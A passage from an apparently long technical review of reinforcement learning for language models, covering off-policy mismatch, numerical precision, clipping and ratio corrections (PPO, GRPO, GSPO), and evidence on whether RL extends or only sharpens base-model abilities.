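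Real errors may not be independent. If they all had the same sign, an error of 0.0001 per token would add up to 1.0 over 10,000 tokens. But errors may be smaller on tokens where the policy is nearly certain, which make up most of the text.

### Stale samples

Taking several gradient steps on each batch is one source of mismatch. Some developers also keep generating responses with an older copy of the weights while training continues, so a response may be several updates out of date by the time the policy learns from it.

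Reusing old samples also repeats chance errors in credit assignment. If one update gives undeserved credit to an opening such as "The", further updates on the same batch raise its probability again without any new evidence. Fresh samples would probably show that the opening made no difference.

Petrenko and colleagues find that repeated updates of this kind speed up the loss of entropy. Strictly on-policy RLOO kept more entropy than PPO-style algorithms in most of their settings. They report that controlling entropy closed the performance gap between off-policy and on-policy training, which suggests that stale samples did much of their damage by reducing entropy.

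### Rounding and different software

The same text can get different probabilities during generation and training even when the weights are identical. Large training runs often use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. The two may add the same numbers in different orders, and because computers round after each operation, the results can differ slightly.

The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. BF16 (bfloat16), the format that hid small weight changes in Shenfeld and colleagues' models, covers a very wide range but spaces its values coarsely. FP16, another 16-bit format, covers a narrower range with values spaced about eight times more finely. The table shows the gap between neighbouring numbers near a token's log-probability.

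| Token probability | Log-probability | BF16 gap | FP16 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.000008 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| 10% | −2.30 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 1% | −4.61 | 0.031 | 0.004 |

Rounding affects rare tokens the most. In BF16, for a token with a 1% probability, the calculated ratio of new to old probability can change only in steps of about 3%. PPO compares this ratio with its clip limits, so rounding can change whether the token gets any further update.

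Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding log-probabilities to BF16 also makes the calculated ratio slightly too high on average. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper limit too early and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late, the opposite of what Clip-Higher is meant to achieve. In their measurements, tokens reached the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often with 16-bit rounding than at full precision. The average bias looks too small to cause this alone, since their formula gives an error of about 0.008% for a token with 1% probability, whereas the clip limit is 20%.

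The fix is to keep the model's outputs in 32-bit precision until after calculating the ratios. Petrenko and colleagues report that such numerical corrections alone produced success rates of 79% and 71% on the normal and challenge tests of AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks in simulated apps. They describe these as the best results on that benchmark. They also cite Qi and colleagues (2025), who reported better results from training in FP16 instead of BF16. However, FP16 has a narrower range, so very small gradients can round to zero unless the software rescales them.

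### Correcting for the mismatch

Matching the software and precision removes the numerical errors at their source, but samples still become stale as the policy changes. The remaining remedies reweight the responses, and each accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance.

The full weight $w(y)$ gives the right average gradient but becomes very noisy for long responses. Truncation reduces the noise by capping the weight. In the 10,000-token example, a cap of 2 cuts the weight's variance from 1.7 to 0.4 but also lowers its average from 1 to 0.8. All of that drop in the average comes from responses that are more probable under the current policy than under the old one.

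PPO and GRPO weight each token separately. A token's ratio stays close to 1, so it adds little noise, but it corrects only for the choice of that token. If the current policy has become twice as likely to write the preceding text, the token's ratio doesn't reflect that.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses a single ratio for the whole response, but takes its $T$-th root:

$$w_{\text{GSPO}}(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

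GSPO takes the nth root of the probability ratio for an n-token response, which gives the geometric average of the token ratios. Its recommended clip range for this average is 0.9997 to 1.0004. The upper limit allows the probability of a 100-token response to rise by about 4% and that of a 10,000-token response to rise 55-fold. Because the root also shrinks the correction for stale samples, GSPO doesn't give exactly the right average gradient.

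Averaging over the response may be especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. A tiny numerical difference can send a token through different parts and greatly change its probability. In the self-published practitioner's guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) credits GSPO with stopping the collapse that token-level ratios can cause in these models.

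### Why clipping hardly mattered in short runs

Clipping hardly mattered in Ahmadian and colleagues' preference training, which is consistent with the later findings. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that when training is strictly on-policy, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping does nothing. The preference runs stayed close to that case because they took only two gradient steps per batch.

Responses in the preference runs were also much shorter than those in later reasoning runs. With the error of 0.01 per token assumed above, a 60-token dialogue response would need a correction factor of about 1.08, and a 12,000-token solution would need one of about 3. The KL penalty also slowed the policy's movement there. Even a low rate of clipping can matter in a long run if it mostly affects rare tokens, because the policy needs those tokens for exploration.

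It is less clear how much entropy collapse affects preference training. A reward model gives nearly every response a different score, so the gradient rarely vanishes, and the KL penalty helps preserve variety. But if more likely responses also score higher, the covariance formula still predicts that entropy will fall, especially when the penalty is weak.

### Does pretraining make a policy more sensitive to bias?

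Agents that learned video games from scratch could often train on large stores of old experience, whereas language models seem to suffer from much smaller mismatches between the training data and the current model. Millidge conjectures that this is because an agent starting from random weights gets little information from each reward, so noise is its main problem. On this account, reusing old experience reduces the noise, and the resulting bias does little harm because almost any rough improvement is useful.

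Millidge suggests that extensive pretraining leaves a model's parameters so finely adjusted that most changes make the model worse. A biased update pushes the parameters consistently in one direction, and more samples average out noise but not bias. On this view, language models do best with methods that are noisy but nearly unbiased, like GRPO with fresh samples.

Millidge calls the account speculative, and none of the work described here tests it. The comparison with game-playing agents is also imperfect, because many of the agents that reused old experience learned to predict the value of each action, using algorithms designed for off-policy data, while policy gradients assume fresh samples. Language models also write far longer sequences between rewards than many game agents' updates have to account for, and long sequences are fragile whatever the starting point, as the arithmetic above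 shows. Some of the remedies fit the conjecture poorly too, since clipping, truncation and GSPO all add bias to make training more stable.

One could test this by training checkpoints from different stages of pretraining with the same deliberate mismatch, on tasks where they start with similar success rates and write responses of similar length. If Millidge is right, the later checkpoints should lose more performance.

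## Whether training reaches beyond what the starting model can do

A training run can stay stable and keep its samples varied without teaching the policy to do anything its starting model couldn't. Many researchers think this is the usual outcome, and that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a language model, making responses it could already produce more likely. The experiments on this question use verifiable rewards, because testing whether a model can solve a problem requires a way to check its solutions.

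### The sharpening argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training reinforces only responses that the policy samples.
2. The samples come from the starting model.
3. Therefore training only reweights what was already there.

The first premise is nearly true of policy-gradient methods. But the same weights determine the probability of every response, so reinforcing one response also changes the probability of others that the policy has never generated.

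The second premise holds only for the first batch, because later samples come from a policy that training has already changed. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of algebraic step right 10% of the time. It will solve problems that need six such steps about once in a million attempts. If training on one-step problems raises the rate to 90%, the model will solve six-step problems 53% of the time, even if it never solved one before. This works only if the skill carries over to longer problems and the training set includes easy ones, since nearly every response would fail if all the problems needed six steps.

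The conclusion depends on what "already there" means. Every language model, even one with random weights, gives every finite text some probability, so in that sense it is trivially true that training only reweights. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counts a problem as accessible only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one in 10,000, training in the example above makes six-step problems accessible. (A KL penalty can limit how much training raises this chance, but many of the runs described below had a weak penalty or none.) The argument can't rule out such gains, so we need experiments to find out how often they happen.

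### Pass@k curves that cross

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared pass@k before and after training, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. Their mathematics runs started from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models. The trained models scored much higher with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. The pattern was similar on programming and visual problems.

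The table follows a GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems, starting from the Qwen2.5-7B base model.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

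In the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4. Much of the later training apparently went into fitting particular problems. Early in training, the drop in pass@256 was small and didn't occur everywhere. On MATH-500, models trained with six different algorithms all had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, and the GRPO model fell below it only with longer training.

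The trained models also solved few problems that the base models missed. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, where training had started from a fine-tuned model, the trained model missed four problems that the fine-tuned model had solved and solved one that it had missed.

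Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's solutions were already typical of the base model. They sampled solutions to two AIME problems from the trained model and found that these had low perplexity under the base model. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so a few unlikely but decisive choices barely change it. Ten choices with a 2% probability each make a 1,000-token solution about $10^{17}$ times less likely but raise its perplexity by only about 4%. The low perplexity therefore shows that the tokens were likely on average under the base model, but not that the base model would often have generated the whole solution.

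By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model, did extend what a model of the same size could do. The distilled model's pass@k was higher than the base model's throughout the tested range. A network of this size could therefore learn to solve more problems than it did through reinforcement learning on its own samples.

Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining both helps and limits exploration. It makes rewards reachable, but most responses that depart from familiar patterns are nonsense and earn no reward, so training pushes the policy back towards those patterns. Lost entropy explains only part of the narrowing. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap. A weak KL penalty might be expected to preserve the starting model's range by keeping the policy close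 to it, but it lowered pass@128 without changing pass@1 much.

### What pass@k can and can't show

The trained model's pass@k curve can cross below the base model's even if the trained model can still solve every problem. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and the other 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%. The trained model can still solve the second problem, but needs about 1,000 attempts instead of 20. The crossing shows that success has become more unequal across problems. A different run could gain the ability to solve some problems and lose it for others without changing the average.

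A model's chance of solving a problem may be above zero even if every sample fails. If 256 samples all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1.2%, and if 8,192 all fail, it is probably below 0.04%.

When $k$ is large, a model can also succeed by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guesser would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts and almost certainly find it within 8,192. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model with more varied answers has more chances to hit the right one by luck. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of final answers across 32 responses and found that reinforcement learning lowered it in every comparison. In one model it fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats even though average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52. So part of the base models' lead at large $k$ could be luck, and keeping token entropy high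 doesn't guarantee varied answers.

To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one validly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six and the trained model for four of six, but that is too few problems to say much. The curves also crossed on programming problems, which is more convincing because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

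### Problems gained and lost

Average scores don't show which problems a model solves, so Wu and colleagues recorded these for each model before and after training. For most models in the table, they drew between 1,024 and 8,192 responses per problem. For OLMo 2, they drew 256 and tested only mathematics.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
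| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of this turnover is noise, because a model tested twice would not solve the same rarely solved problems both times. Noise produces gains and losses equally often, so it could easily explain why Phi-4 gained 16 problems and lost 23, but not why ProRL gained 36 and lost 163.

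The ProRL results matter most here because Liu, Diao and colleagues had claimed the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, and that sharpening is typical only of subjects the base model already knows well. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the method started from a distilled model and combined GRPO with measures to preserve exploration, including a KL penalty with periodic reference resets that let the policy move further from its starting point. Liu and three other *ProRL* authors also worked on the later paper.

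The retest partly supports ProRL. Of the 48 problems that version 2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. At the largest sample sizes tested, version 1 also kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring the points of a network. On other puzzles, training made the model more reliable but didn't enable it to solve new problems. In a harder set of colouring problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024.

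Version 1's starting model had missed only 136 mathematics problems, so there was little left to gain, and training gained five of them. There was more left to gain in the other subjects, where training gained 31 of the 705 missed problems.

Some apparent gains on puzzles may only reflect formatting. The starting model often wrote answers in a form that the checker rejected, such as a row of digits without spaces, so a model that had learned only the right format could seem to have learned to solve the puzzle. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker more tolerant before comparing the models.

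They also compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with DAPO, using the same starting model and dataset. With 256 samples, SFT solved at least as many problems as the starting model on all six mathematics tests, while DAPO solved fewer than the starting model on four. On Minerva, DAPO solved 41% of problems with one sample and SFT solved 36%, but with 256 samples DAPO solved 55% and SFT 67%. SFT could learn from solutions the model hadn't written, as in Yue and colleagues' distillation result.

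### Combining known skills

A model might know every step of a solution without ever combining them. Learning to combine them would in practice be a new ability, even if no step was new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they taught a model two functions separately and withheld combinations of them. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine the functions, and it could also do so in new cases.

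Qu studied when this works, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 47219 gives 72194 and then 02194. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and the reward required every intermediate string to be correct. Qu gave three small models different supervised fine-tuning, then the same GRPO training. The table shows pass@1 on new problems before and after GRPO, with the later figures averaged over three runs.

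| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

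After learning F and G separately, all three models carried out either operation almost perfectly, but two of the models never learned to combine the operations. A hundred examples of combinations were enough to produce occasional successes, which reinforcement learning could then build on. In those cases reinforcement learning also raised pass@64, for example from 7% to 32% in Qwen2.5, so it did more than make the models reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

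Gemma seems to be an exception because it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each before training, although Qu later found that it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 20,000. GRPO raised its accuracy on new problems to almost half. This can be called sharpening if a one-in-20,000 behaviour counts as already present, but someone limited to 64 samples per problem would see it as a new ability.

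Qu proposes checking, before training, how often the model produces complete solutions and whether it can carry out the individual steps. If it often produces complete solutions and can carry out the steps, reinforcement learning should mostly make existing solutions more reliable. If it knows the steps but can't combine them, it may need examples of combined steps, partial rewards or easier problems first. If it lacks the steps, it needs to learn them before reinforcement learning can help.

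The second question is hard to answer because models that had seen G only within 300 combinations still failed to carry out G alone, although they used it correctly in some complete solutions. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that testing individual steps improves predictions beyond those based on complete solutions. The task is also artificial, and real mathematics rarely divides so neatly into steps.

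### Reinforcement learning early in pretraining

Most experiments use finished base models, whose pretraining data researchers can't control. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. They saved copies during pretraining and applied reinforcement learning, SFT, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning to each copy. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer, a small reward for format and a weak KL penalty.

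After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. A common rule of thumb for efficient pretraining recommends about 20 billion tokens for a model of this size, five times as many. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone beat SFT alone on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning, although it used no written solutions.

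The 18% comes from a successful run, and reinforcement learning does not work reliably at 4 billion tokens. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed under a different random seed, and Bansal and colleagues report results from the runs that worked. In the failed run they show, the model seems to have learned little beyond the format. Its pass@1 barely improved and its pass@32 fell. Its training reward was almost the same as in the successful run, and the difference appeared only on problems outside the training set.

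The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on whether SFT came first. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretrained model. After SFT on the same problems, it still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, which SFT had already increased. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening comes from the preceding SFT, not reinforcement learning itself.

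That conclusion is too broad, because Yue and colleagues also started their mathematics runs directly from base models, and their curves still crossed. One likely reason for the difference is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 samples, whereas the curves in Yue and colleagues' runs crossed at tens or hundreds, so both results can be right. Another possibility is that Qwen's pretraining data contained many worked solutions and had some of the same effect as SFT. The early models also had much more room to improve. The evidence shows that pass@32 can rise when the starting model is weak, but not that the rise would persist at $k = 1{,}000$.

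Training on varied demonstrations expanded the range of problems the model could solve more than training on its own samples did. The training set had about 23 correct solutions to each problem. SFT on all of them gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than direct reinforcement learning, but SFT on one solution per problem did not. Averaging the updates from SFT and reinforcement learning at every step gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but a lower pass@1.

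Direct reinforcement learning helped less on the harder MATH problems, where it stayed behind SFT followed by reinforcement learning. A larger model with 4 billion parameters was more accurate before training but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding about 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain substantially and brought direct reinforcement learning level with SFT. Across these experiments, models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

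Drawing more samples couldn't replace that preparation. In a separate test, training with groups of 64 responses per problem reached about the same accuracy as training with groups of five, and the smaller groups usually took less computation to reach it.

### Exploring on purpose

If ordinary sampling finds too few unusual solutions, the reward could favour novelty. The difficulty is deciding what counts as new. A different choice of words can express the same idea, and random text is novel but useless. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, take their measure from the pretrained model itself. As the model reads a response, it computes a list of numbers at each token, called a hidden state, from which it predicts the next token. Averaging these over the response gives a vector $h_i$, and the novelty bonus for response $i$ in a group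 of $G$ is

$$b_i = h_i^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{G} h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The bonus is large when few other responses point in the same direction. Suppose three responses have the vector (1, 0), a fourth has (0, 1), and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The first three each get a bonus of $1/3.1 = 0.32$, and the fourth gets $1/1.1 = 0.91$. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which the method compresses to 512.

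GRPO then trains on the check's reward plus a multiple of this bonus. Even when every response in a group fails, their rewards now differ, so the policy moves towards the unusual ones, although the bonus is no evidence that this is the right direction. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, even a small bonus would produce a full-sized update in such a group.

Tuyls and colleagues first tested the measure without any training. They sampled a large pool of responses and used the bonus to decide which ones to check. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking over 50% more efficient on four tasks than picking responses at random. Stronger models generally benefited more, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model got no benefit or did worse. The method also failed on responses sampled at high temperature, probably because incoherent text looked novel. A useful measure of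 novelty therefore seems to depend on good pretraining.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with ordinary GRPO again fell below the starting model at large $k$, whereas the same model trained with the bonus matched or exceeded the starting model. On the 2024 AIME, 80 samples from the policy trained with the bonus solved as many problems as 256 from the GRPO policy. Another method, which gives extra reward to correct responses to which the policy assigns low probability, did slightly better on the AIME with fewer than 64 samples and worse with more.

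The policy trained with the bonus also gave responses that were less likely under the starting model than those from GRPO. Low likelihood alone is weak evidence, since nonsense is also unlikely, but together with the higher pass@k it suggests that the policy was finding some correct solutions that ordinary training misses. The clearest benefit was avoiding the usual loss of range. It is less certain how far deliberate exploration can extend a model's range, because the tests stopped at 256 samples and the AIME has only 30 problems.

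### What carries over to human preferences

None of these experiments trained on human preferences. Training can't reinforce a response unless the policy samples it, and this part of the argument is the most likely to carry over to RLHF because it follows from the algorithm, not the kind of reward. The usual KL penalty in RLHF also limits how far the policy can move from the starting model.

Such limits matter less for changes in style, where a fine-tuned model can usually already write what people want. Training may only need to make those responses reliable, in which case sharpening is enough. A user normally sees one answer to a question, so a fall in pass@256 would matter little to them if the first answer improved.

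A loss of variety matters more when people want several different ideas or ask for stories repeatedly. Bansal and colleagues saw pass@32 fall when reinforcement learning followed SFT. RLHF usually follows SFT too, so it may carry a similar risk. But pass@k requires a definition of a correct answer, which most preference tasks lack. A comparable test would have people judge the best of many responses and count the distinct good ones.

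Novelty bonuses are the hardest to transfer from mathematics checkers to reward models. A checker still rejects a strange response that is wrong, but with a reward model the bonus would push the policy towards unfamiliar text, where the scores are least reliable. Tuyls and colleagues leave this transfer as an open problem, noting that any method for it would also have to prevent the policy from exploiting errors in the reward.
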